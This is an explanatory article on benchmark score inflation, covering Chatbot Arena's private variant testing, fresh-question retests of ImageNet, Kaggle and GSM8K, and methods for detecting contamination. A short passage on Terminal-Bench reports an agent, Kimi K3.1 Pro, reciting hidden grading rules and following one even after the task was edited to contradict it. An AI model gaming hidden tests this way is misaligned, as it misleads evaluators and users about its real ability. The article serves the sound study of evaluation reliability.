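Suppose two companies have models that all have a true rating of 1300. One submits a single model and can expect a score of 1300. The other tests 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, publishes the best score, and can expect about 1313. The second company will finish ahead 27 times out of 28 (96%), because each of the 28 entries is equally likely to get the top score.

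A model that really was 13 points better would win only about 52% of the votes, so users would hardly notice the difference. But a gap of that size can move a model several places in the ranking, since four other models scored between Cohere's two identical copies, which were 17 points apart.

### When the variants differ in quality

Companies usually test variants that differ from one another. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of *t*. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(*t*² + *s*²), and the best of 27 will exceed the average variant by about 2.0 times that. Part of the lead is real, and luck accounts for a share of

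*s*² / (*t*² + *s*²).

With *t* at 20 points and *s* at 6.3, the top-scoring variant is rated about 42 points above the average. About 38 of those points are real and 4 are luck, so its rating is about 4 points too high, compared with 13 when the variants were equally good.

Singh and colleagues treat the whole lift as bias. For someone deciding whether to use the released model, only 4 points are misleading, because the model really is better than the other variants at winning votes. The other 38 points matter to someone comparing the companies. A rival may have trained equally good variants, but if it has to guess which one to submit, it loses those 38 points on average.

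A model can also win more votes without being more useful. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) remarks that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do well. A company that chooses among variants by their votes may therefore end up selecting for style rather than usefulness. Collecting more votes from the same visitors won't reveal this form of benchmark overfitting.

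A rating based only on new votes is free of the bias due to luck, because the errors in those votes had no influence on which variant the company chose. If the site keeps the old votes in the calculation, the bias shrinks gradually. An excess of 13 points from 3,000 old votes falls to about 8 after 2,000 new votes and to about 3 after 9,000.

### Arena's reply

The operators first replied on social media, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." Willison was disappointed, because a company can decide which model to release after seeing all the scores. He wanted each top entry to include the number of variants the company had tested and the scores of the others.

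Arena then published a longer reply, mainly disputing the original paper's estimate that the effect was 100 points or more. Arena said those numbers came from bell curves whose width the researchers had picked arbitrarily. Its own simulation, which *Feedback on Figure 7* describes as starting from real voting data, gave an advantage of about 11 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each.

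In their revised paper, Singh and colleagues give 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary box still has about 100 points for 10. They separately calculate 17.7 points for 50 identical variants. Their formula is approximate and gives somewhat high results, and the exact figure under their assumptions is about 14. The two sides are therefore close on how much luck alone can add.

They remain far apart on variants that differ. Testing 20 variants gives a 50-point advantage only if their true ratings have a standard deviation of about 26 points. The 38-point gap between Cohere's two larger models is compatible with that, but it is only one pair, and the companies haven't published their variants' ratings.

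*Feedback on Figure 7* also argues that choosing a truly better variant isn't a bias, since "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". That is a good defence of the winner's rating, but it doesn't address the researchers' complaint that some companies got far more chances than others to find a winner.

Arena pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies in the live test overlap, so there is no evidence that they perform differently. Singh and colleagues knew the copies were the same model and wanted to show that a company could gain by publishing the luckier score. They included the margins in the revised paper and kept the test in their later conference slides.

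Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that anyone could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues counted fewer for Cohere, and said that Cohere's private variants on the main leaderboard were part of their study and the first Cohere had submitted. They found no private models from academic labs, and concluded that only some developers had known they could test several variants. Arena promised to state explicitly that all developers could do this, which suggests that the earlier rules hadn't made it clear.

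The last dispute was about training data. Companies that test on the site also receive visitors' questions, and Singh and colleagues trained small models with different amounts of this data to see how much it helped. With none, their model beat a Llama model on 23.5% of the prompts in the ArenaHard test. When 70% of the training data came from the site, it won on 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to live voting. The experiment shows that a developer could overfit to such questions, but it doesn't measure how much any company did.

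The researchers asked Arena to keep the score of every tested variant permanently visible and to limit how many each company could test. Sara Hooker, one of the researchers and head of Cohere's research lab at the time, told BetaKit, "We want changes to the arena" (*Cohere Labs head calls "unreliable" AI leaderboard rankings a "crisis"*).

### Private testing in 2026

In its reply, Arena instead promised to label a released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than 10 variants at the same time. By 30 April 2026 the rule had become broader. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, any score based on votes from before a model's release is "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in.

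Arena also tightened the rules for companies that want a score published shortly before a model's general release. They must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release, and Arena removes the score if the released model is different. This addresses the problem with Meta's Llama 4 entry.

Private testing continues under Arena's April 2026 policy, which lets companies test several variants, receive the results privately, and withdraw a variant before its rating settles. A later, undated version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, has the same rules. Neither version requires anyone to publish the number of variants or the scores of the ones that lost, so readers can't tell which row of the table applies to a new model.

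Arena has also lowered the required number of votes, from 3,000 at the time of the dispute to 1,000, though it says it typically collects more. The best of 27 equally good variants would start out about 22 points too high at 1,000 votes, compared with 13 at 3,000. The preliminary label is a warning to readers about this, but the policy doesn't specify how many new votes are enough or whether Arena drops the old ones.

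Arena may be reluctant to go further because it supports itself by selling evaluations to AI companies, among other customers, and a strict limit on variants would restrict some of those companies.

### Many checkpoints on one fixed set of problems

The same calculation applies to a lab that tests many checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) or many prompts on one fixed set of problems. If each checkpoint has a 50% chance of solving each of 200 problems, the standard deviation of its score is

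√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points.

The best of 27 independent scores will average about 57%, even though every checkpoint has a true success rate of 50%. If the lab published all 27 scores, readers could average them and get close to 50%. They can't do this when it publishes only the best, and OpenAI's unreported failures in August 2026 leave them with the same difficulty.

The excess is usually smaller in practice because checkpoints of one model tend to solve the same problems. Suppose all 27 always solve the same 50 easy problems, always fail the same 50 hard ones, and have an even chance of solving each of the other 100. The standard deviation falls to 2.5 points, and the best score averages about 55%.

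Retesting is also harder than on Chatbot Arena, where new votes bring new questions. In the example with 100 even-chance problems, rerunning the winning checkpoint on the same 200 problems would bring its score back to about 50%, because its lead came from luck on a single run. But a checkpoint or prompt may also win because it happens to suit those particular problems, and only new problems would reveal that overfitting.

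## ImageNet, Kaggle and GSM8K retested with fresh questions

Between 2018 and 2024, researchers looked for benchmark overfitting in the photographs of ImageNet, the prediction contests on Kaggle and the school arithmetic of GSM8K. Each time, they compared scores on the familiar questions with scores on questions that developers had not been able to use. The models in these studies are long out of date, but the studies are still useful because they show how to tell apart the several reasons a score can fall on new questions.

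### How scores give away a test

A test's answers can leak even if nobody trains a model on its questions, because every score contains a little information about them. In the simplest case, a contestant changes one answer, submits again and sees whether the score rises. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, a 2016 paper on contest design, warns that contestants may work out hidden answers from a public ranking to get more training data.

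Nobody has to learn the answers one at a time. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant who never reads them submits 400 answer sheets filled in by coin flips. Some score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. She reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, which brings the average of all 400 to about 51.3%. Then she lets the sheets vote on each question. The majority will be right on about

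Φ(0.8 × √(400/1,000)) ≈ 69%

of the questions, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below *x*. On 1,000 new questions, the same 400 sheets would get 50%.

Developers do something milder when they keep only the changes that raise their test score. Some of those changes will have helped only on that test. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets*, a 2020 review, describes a contest with almost 2,000 participants that used data about the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. Lubos Motl's team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. It led the public ranking but came eighth on the hidden data.

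### New photographs for ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish" and "throne", and a model has to name the class of each photograph. By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same test photographs for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could.

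Recht and colleagues took candidate photographs from about the same years as ImageNet's and from the same photo-sharing site, Flickr. Then they paid online workers to look at grids of 48 images and pick out those that showed, say, a goldfish. At least ten workers saw each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of those workers who picked it, and a low frequency suggests that the image is unclear or has the wrong label. Because the grids also contained some of the original test photographs, the researchers could choose new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals.

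Every model did worse on the new set, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking barely changed.

| Model | Old images | New images | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

With 10,000 images, luck in the choice of photographs explains a difference of about one point at most. That leaves overfitting to the old images, or a difference between the two sets. A single model can't separate these, so Recht and colleagues looked at the whole range. The newer models came out of more years of tuning on the old images, so overfitting should have cost them the most. Instead, accuracy followed a line:

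new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

A model that improved from 70% to 80% on the old images improved from about 57.5% to 68.6% on the new ones, a slightly bigger gain. The same group had reported a similar pattern a year earlier in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), which used a set of much smaller images. Accuracy dropped by 4 to 10 points, with newer models losing less.

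Recht and colleagues therefore thought the new photographs were slightly harder. To find out how much the choice of images mattered, they drew three test sets from the same pool of candidates and removed mislabelled images from each.

| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Require a selection frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
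| Take the ten most-selected images in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

Changing the rule moved the average score by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst neural networks that came after AlexNet.

The results suggest that models had not just been recognising images they had already seen, although Discover Magazine later presented the experiment as evidence that they had. The results don't rule out overfitting completely, because the ranking would have looked just as stable if every model had lost about the same number of points to it.

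### Lucky votes in the new image set

The matched set had an average selection frequency of 73%, compared with 71% for the original photographs, so by this measure it should have been no harder.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced the problem to the small number of workers who judged each image. With about ten votes per image, a high selection frequency is partly due to chance. Chance affected the two sets differently because ImageNet's creators had already filtered their photographs for clarity, while the pool of new candidates contained more unclear images.

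Suppose that workers pick a clear image 90% of the time and an unclear one 60% of the time. Clear images make up 90% of the original set but only 30% of the new pool. Now take only images that exactly eight of ten workers picked. A clear image gets eight votes with a probability of 19.4%, and an unclear one with a probability of 12.1%. The share of clear images among those with eight votes is then

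original set: 0.9 × 0.194 / (0.9 × 0.194 + 0.1 × 0.121) ≈ 94%

new pool: 0.3 × 0.194 / (0.3 × 0.194 + 0.7 × 0.121) ≈ 41%.

Matching the votes would therefore produce a new set with many more unclear images. This is another case of regression to the mean, here in the choice of questions.

Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to 40 workers per image. The original photographs now averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new photographs, which had led by two points, now trailed by 4.5. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5.

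The correction also weakened one of the original arguments. The slope of the line fell to 1.01 ± 0.09, so newer models may not have gained more on the new images than on the old. But gains on the old images still carried over almost one for one, which would be unlikely if the models had seriously overfitted. Engstrom and colleagues suspected that other quirks of the voting explained some of the remaining 3.6 points, though overfitting could also explain part of it.

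The new photographs were harder for models than for people. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, by Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, had five trained people label images from both sets. On the 590 object classes, human accuracy was 4 points above the best model on the old images and 11 points above it on the new ones. Overfitting would widen the gap, but so would new photographs that are unclear in ways that affect models more than people. A human comparison can therefore miss a change in difficulty that affects models.

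### Kaggle's public and hidden scores

Kaggle's contests avoid the matching problem. Contestants submit answers for a whole test set, which Kaggle has split in two, usually at random. During the contest they see only their score on one part, the public score, and the hidden score on the other part decides the winner. With a random split, neither part should be harder except by luck, so if public scores are higher than hidden ones on average, overfitting is the likely reason.

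Roelofs and colleagues examined 120 contests, 34 of which used plain accuracy as the score. In most of those 34, average public and hidden accuracy differed by no more than two points, and gaps in the two directions roughly balanced. The five contests with larger gaps all had other defects. One had only 90 public test examples, and another took about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people.

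Small tests are noisy as well as easy to overfit. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the standard deviation of the score is about 4.2 points on 90 examples and 0.4 points on 10,000. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against this kind of overfitting.

The busiest of the 34 contests received 35,247 submissions and had about 249,000 public examples. At 80% accuracy, the standard deviation of a score on a test that large is 0.08 percentage points. By the same reasoning as for Chatbot Arena's variants, the best score among 35,000 equally good entries would be about 4.2 standard deviations too high, or only a third of a point.

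Roelofs and colleagues found signs of mild overfitting. In many contests, gaps were larger than chance would predict, more so among the top tenth of submissions than among teams' first attempts. But the effect on accuracy was usually less than one point.

Other researchers have been more worried about overfitting. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests, found that submissions sometimes overfit the public rankings, so it uses the hidden ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) picks out the contests with the biggest differences between public and hidden scores. Neither contradicts the result for typical contests, since a survey that looks for the largest gaps will mostly find exceptions. Rankings also exaggerate the problem, since a little luck can move an entry many places, as on Chatbot Arena. Roelofs and colleagues therefore compared scores.

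Real contestants overfit so little after so many attempts partly because they don't use every score as efficiently as the contestant with the coin flips did. They mostly choose among sensible models, which tend to make the same mistakes, so a lucky set of questions helps all the models and gives little reason to prefer one. People may also ignore tiny improvements, which Blum and Hardt (2015) made a rule for public rankings in *The Ladder*.

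These results are less reassuring for language models. Kaggle contestants couldn't normally train on the hidden answers, but when a language model is trained on much of the web, its training data may include a public test and its solutions.

### GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In one problem, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the solver must work out how many pages he writes in a year. For several years, developers used GSM8K as a standard test of mathematical reasoning.

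Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) created GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They worked at Scale AI, which supplies training data, and spent about $180,000 on human question writers and checkers. The writers did not use language models.

Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed the same number of steps. A second person then solved the new problem without seeing the answer, and Scale AI discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. Their answers tended to be slightly larger than GSM8K's, which can make arithmetic harder for a model. Zhang and colleagues therefore dropped another 170 problems so that the answers in the two sets would be similar in size, which left 1,205.

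In the first version of the study, in May 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported drops of up to 13 points, the largest for the small model Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL. In the revised version, the largest drop was 8 points, for Yi-6B-Chat, which fell from 43.7% to 35.7%. Between the two versions, they removed some of the original 1,250 questions and raised the limit on a model's answer from 256 to 1,000 tokens, because the lower limit cut some solutions short. Either change could have affected the drops.

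The reported drop of "up to 8 points" is a selected result, because it is the largest among 63 models. Even if no model had overfitted, chance would probably have given one of them a drop of about four points. The largest gain, 3.8 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash, is about what chance would produce, but the largest drops are well beyond that.

The drops also clustered in certain model families. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. Scores for the leading models of the time hardly changed: GPT-4o went from 93.1% on GSM8K to 92.9% on GSM1k, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 80.2% to 82.4%.

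Even the models whose scores fell could do arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved half of them, so memorised answers can't explain most of its original score.

### Did the new arithmetic problems happen to be harder?

Scores may drop on new questions because of benchmark overfitting, contamination or a harder test set. The new ImageNet photographs had also seemed well matched to the originals, so the difficulty of GSM1k, the new counterpart to GSM8K, needs careful checking.

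In one of several checks on whether GSM1k was comparable to GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues showed people four old problems and one new one, and offered a reward for finding the new one. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In another check, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. With so few people, this check could have missed a difference in difficulty of 10% or more.

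"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" also tested models too old to have trained on GSM8K. In principle, such a model can do worse on the new questions only if they are harder for it. But the largest version of GPT-2 solved 0.9% of the GSM8K problems and 0.7% of the new ones, which is too few to reveal much about difficulty.

Better evidence comes from models that had almost the same score on the old problems:

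| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.7% | 80.6% | −1.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | +3.8 |
| Phi-3 Mini (4k) | 78.8% | 74.8% | −4.0 |

A harder set should lower the scores of equally good models by similar amounts, as it did with ImageNet. But models within four points of each other on GSM8K were almost nine points apart on GSM1k, and some improved. Differences in difficulty can't easily explain that, so the old scores of some models were probably too high. The refreshed coding benchmarks lack this kind of matching, so their drops are much harder to interpret.

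Matching difficulty doesn't separate overfitting from contamination, however. For that, Zhang and colleagues measured how familiar each model was with GSM8K. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and it usually gives a higher one to text it has seen in training. They averaged the logarithm of this probability over the characters of the old test problems:

familiarity = (1/*c*) × Σ log *p*(next token, given the tokens before it),

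where *c* is the number of characters. Models that were more familiar with GSM8K tended to drop more, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (0.32 in the first version). This suggests that contamination played a part. But squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so familiarity accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in how the models ranked by drop.

Math-Shepherd was an exception, with one of the largest drops but a fairly low familiarity score. Its developers had trained it with feedback on individual solution steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that this feedback had passed on information about GSM8K's solutions. The Llemma models were also an exception. They had high familiarity scores, and their public training data included a few GSM8K problems, yet their accuracy hardly dropped. Developers can also overfit by collecting training problems that resemble the test, or by releasing whichever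 checkpoint scores best on it.

The leading models may have seen GSM8K as well. Zhang and colleagues noted that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop on the new questions, and thought it unlikely that the company had kept the test problems from its largest model alone. They thought it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems anyway, so having seen them adds little to its score.

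By June 2024 the best reported scores on GSM8K were above 95%, and the benchmark has long since stopped distinguishing between leading models. Scale AI kept GSM1k private at first but promised to release it later. It now offers the set for download on its *gsm1k* Hugging Face page, so newer models may have trained on GSM1k too.

### The 2026 retest of GSM-Symbolic

An easier way to get fresh questions is to change the names and numbers in old ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each. Almost all of the 25 models they tested did worse on the variants, and they concluded that the models weren't really reasoning.

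Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The main difference was that Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a test that took each model's old score as exact. That score comes from only 100 problems, the same ones the 5,000 variants are based on. A score of 80% on 100 questions can easily be three or four points too high or too low, and writing more variants doesn't make it more precise. Mirzadeh and colleagues also wrote that extensive statistical testing would not add much to their paper's main point.

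The other 12 models showed no significant change, but they may still have been affected, since 100 problems may be too few to detect a small drop. If no model had been affected, only about one in 20 should have crossed the usual significance threshold by chance.

But the new questions were also harder in one respect, because Długosz and colleagues found that they contained larger numbers than the originals. Zhang and colleagues had removed the same problem from GSM1k by discarding questions. Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, so changing a 40 to a 400 adds one. Once they allowed for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

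They then changed the prompt for those eight models, for example by asking for a short computer program instead of a worked solution. In five of them, the drop stopped being significant under all four alternative prompts. A new answer format might have hidden the drop by making any memorised solutions harder to recall, but it might also have spared the models arithmetic they were bad at.

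## Methods for detecting selection, overfitting and contamination

Few investigators can afford to write a new version of a benchmark, as Scale AI did with GSM1k, but there are cheaper methods. Which of these they can use depends mainly on whether they have only the published scores, access to the model, or the developer's records of every attempt.

### When only the scores are public

If developers tune their models to certain benchmarks, or publish only flattering scores, their models should look stronger on the benchmarks they report than on the ones they ignore. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model of capability *C* gets this score on a benchmark of difficulty *D*:

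score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *α* sets how steeply the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the formula to 1,324 scores gave every model a capability, even if two models had never taken the same test. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

The researchers called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight AI labs had ever published a score on it. The other benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later, which left nine optimized-for and ten others. They then estimated each model's capability twice, once from each group.

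Capabilities measured 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks, or about a fifth of a year's progress. To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers also split the benchmarks at random many times. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so there was no significant evidence that developers were optimizing for benchmarks or reporting scores strategically.

The test could have missed a moderate effect. The average p-value implies that the gap would have had to reach roughly 0.2 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress, to be significant. If even one lab reports a benchmark, the test also puts it in the optimized-for group for every model, so averaging would largely hide heavy overfitting by one company. Developers may also tune to benchmarks they never report, which would raise scores in both groups.

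A positive result would have been ambiguous too, because labs may report tests of the skills they work on most. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code, but memorized bug fixes could produce the same pattern.

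A missing score is even harder to interpret. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no results on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests that the best models have almost mastered. Developers may also skip a benchmark because of its cost or for marketing reasons, so a missing score isn't evidence of a poor result.

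### Funnel plots and p-curves

Researchers in medicine and psychology look for publication effects with methods such as the funnel plot, which plots many estimates of the same quantity against their precision. Estimates from small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average, and those from large studies should lie close to it, forming a funnel. If researchers leave disappointing small studies unpublished, one side of the wide end will have fewer points. Small studies may also differ from large ones for a legitimate reason, such as easier problems, so a lopsided funnel doesn't prove that anyone hid results.

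A p-curve plots the p-values of only the statistically significant results, usually those below 0.05. If there is no real effect, p-values are spread evenly, and a fifth of the significant ones should fall between 0.04 and 0.05. If the effect is real and each study had an 80% chance of detecting it, only about 3% should fall there and about 74% should be below 0.01. A cluster just under 0.05 suggests that researchers kept changing their analysis until the result became significant. The method can't count unpublished studies, and a mixture of real and false effects can still produce a curve that looks like evidence of a real effect.

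Funnel plots and p-curves can rarely be used on AI scores. A funnel plot needs repeated estimates of one quantity at different levels of precision, but developers usually publish one score per model, often without a margin of error. They also tend to use the same questions, so even 50 scores on a 500-question benchmark would have similar precision and wouldn't form a funnel. A p-curve needs p-values, which leaderboard scores and mathematical proofs don't have.

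### When investigators can search the data or question the model

The most direct test for contamination is to search the training data for the test questions. Outsiders usually don't have the data, so they search the web instead. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) did this for MMLU, flagging a question if a web page shared at least 30% of its eight-word sequences and contained the correct answer. A match shows that a model could have seen the answer, but not that the developer trained on that page.

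Overlap searches also raise false alarms. Oren, Meister and colleagues point out in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) that SQuAD, a reading test, takes its passages from Wikipedia, so a model may have seen the passages without the questions. The searches miss reworded copies too. These matter because training on altered test questions can raise scores almost as much as training on clean examples of the same kind, according to experiments described in the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026).

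A benchmark's creators can make leaks easier to find by putting a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file. Developers can then filter documents containing the string out of their training data, and an investigator can give a model the first half and see if it produces the rest. A correct completion is strong evidence that the model saw the string, which is too long and random to guess, but the model may have seen it on a page about the benchmark rather than with the questions. A failure is only weak evidence that the questions didn't leak, because people may have copied them without the string. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, puts markers in its public and private questions. It cautions that its safeguards don't prevent every kind of gaming and work "only for entries we can re-run".

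Investigators can also ask the model to complete a truncated question or fill in a hidden answer option. Wohnig and colleagues cite an audit in which GPT-4 recovered hidden MMLU answers 57% of the time. But the visible part of a question contains clues, so a capable model may work out the rest without having seen the question before.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) avoids this problem by looking for leaked questions without showing the model any part of them. The researchers tested four base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test. They counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any options and the reference answer, apart from differences in capitals and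 spacing.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous sentences) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

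Baidu's ERNIE model reproduced the misspelling "examble" from a HumanEval problem. A match this exact is very hard to explain without contamination. Exact matches on WinoGrande are an exception, because its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model given one sentence can write the other without having trained on it. A lack of matches doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated, since it may have trained on a question that it doesn't reproduce when prompted.

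*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also recalculates each model's score with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2% to 68.6%, which takes it from first to last of the four. This penalty is probably much too harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. But only 19.9% of the questions had no detected leak, so on those it got

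17.2 / 19.9 ≈ 86%

right, compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. If the two groups were equally difficult, and the first really was clean, the leak added about five points to the score, not 74. The true effect could be larger if ERNIE had also memorised many of the questions it didn't recite.

Investigators can look for signs that an agent knows about hidden tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned possible hidden grading rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. When asked to list its instructions for a task on harmonising a tune in the style of Bach, it gave the four vocal ranges from the hidden test. A model might guess some of these rules, since singers' ranges are fairly standard, and an automatic judge did the counting. These results come from a repeat of an audit by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker,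 who had a stronger check. They edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and K3.1 still followed the hidden rule.

### The question-order test

Unlike these methods, the one designed by Oren and colleagues has a known rate of false alarms. The order of questions in most benchmarks is arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the benchmark should not systematically favour the published order. A model trained on the file may favour it because it has memorised which question follows which, as ERNIE apparently had.

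The investigator joins the questions in their published order and asks the model for the probability it assigns to the whole text. She then shuffles the questions and repeats this, say, 99 times. The p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of shuffles the model finds more likely) / (1 + number of shuffles).

If the model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to each of 99 shuffled orders, *p* is 1/100. An uncontaminated model would produce a result this extreme only 1% of the time. This guarantee requires no knowledge of the training data, but it holds only if the published order is arbitrary.

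Getting a much smaller p-value this way would take an enormous number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore divided the test into about 50 blocks and shuffled the questions within each one. For each block, they subtracted the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from the log-probability of the original order, then used a t-test to check whether the average difference was above zero. This version's guarantee is approximate and becomes more accurate with more blocks.

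The method was tested on a small model deliberately trained on ten test sets. It found all seven that appeared ten or more times in the training data and none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

Oren and colleagues' test detects only copies that preserve the order of a benchmark's questions, so it misses questions that leaked one at a time or in reworded form. It also requires the probability a model assigns to text the investigator supplies, and many companies don't provide this for their leading models. The test can also give false positives when a benchmark's questions have a natural order. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of MMLU's files because the test flagged them even for models that couldn't have trained on them. They recommend that benchmark creators shuffle their questions before publication and state that they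 have done so.

### Changed questions and training cutoffs

An investigator can also change a question and see whether the score drops. MaxxBench does this for 89 programming tasks by altering the requirements or the starting code. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reran the test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Contamination or overfitting could explain these drops, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder, as larger numbers could in GSM-Symbolic. A small drop doesn't rule out contamination, because the model may still recognise the altered question.

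Comparing problems from before and after a model's training cutoff has a similar weakness, since the newer problems may be harder. A second model with a later cutoff can help estimate the change in difficulty. Suppose a model trained on data up to January solves 60% of last year's problems and 45% of those published from February to June, while another, trained on data up to June, solves 62% and 58%. Both sets could be in the second model's training data, so its four-point drop is a rough measure of the change in difficulty. Contamination would then account for about 11 points of the first model's 15-point drop. This assumes that the second model has memorized the new problems as thoroughly as the old ones, which may be false because older problems have had more time to spread across the web.

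### How reliable the detectors are on newer models

Many automatic detectors rely on the assumption that a model is more confident about text it was trained on. That assumption works badly for reasoning models, which developers train to think through a problem before answering. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small models on half the questions from six benchmarks and tested whether ten detectors could identify that half.

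For one of the models, this contamination raised the average score from 38.4%, after clean training, to 47.2%. At first the best detector ranked a leaked question above a clean one 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Every detector got worse after the researchers gave the model a short course of reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers to practice problems. The benefit of the leak largely remained, as the contaminated model still scored 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a clean model with the same training. When Wang and colleagues contaminated finished reasoning models, most detectors did little better than guessing.

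Leading models are much larger, so the exact figures may not carry over. But they also go through far more reinforcement learning, which would probably make leaks even harder to detect. *DVD* (2026) also found that widely used detectors fail on reworded questions. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reported that Min-K%++, a common detector, scored 0.21 to 0.42 on one model, where guessing would give 0.5.

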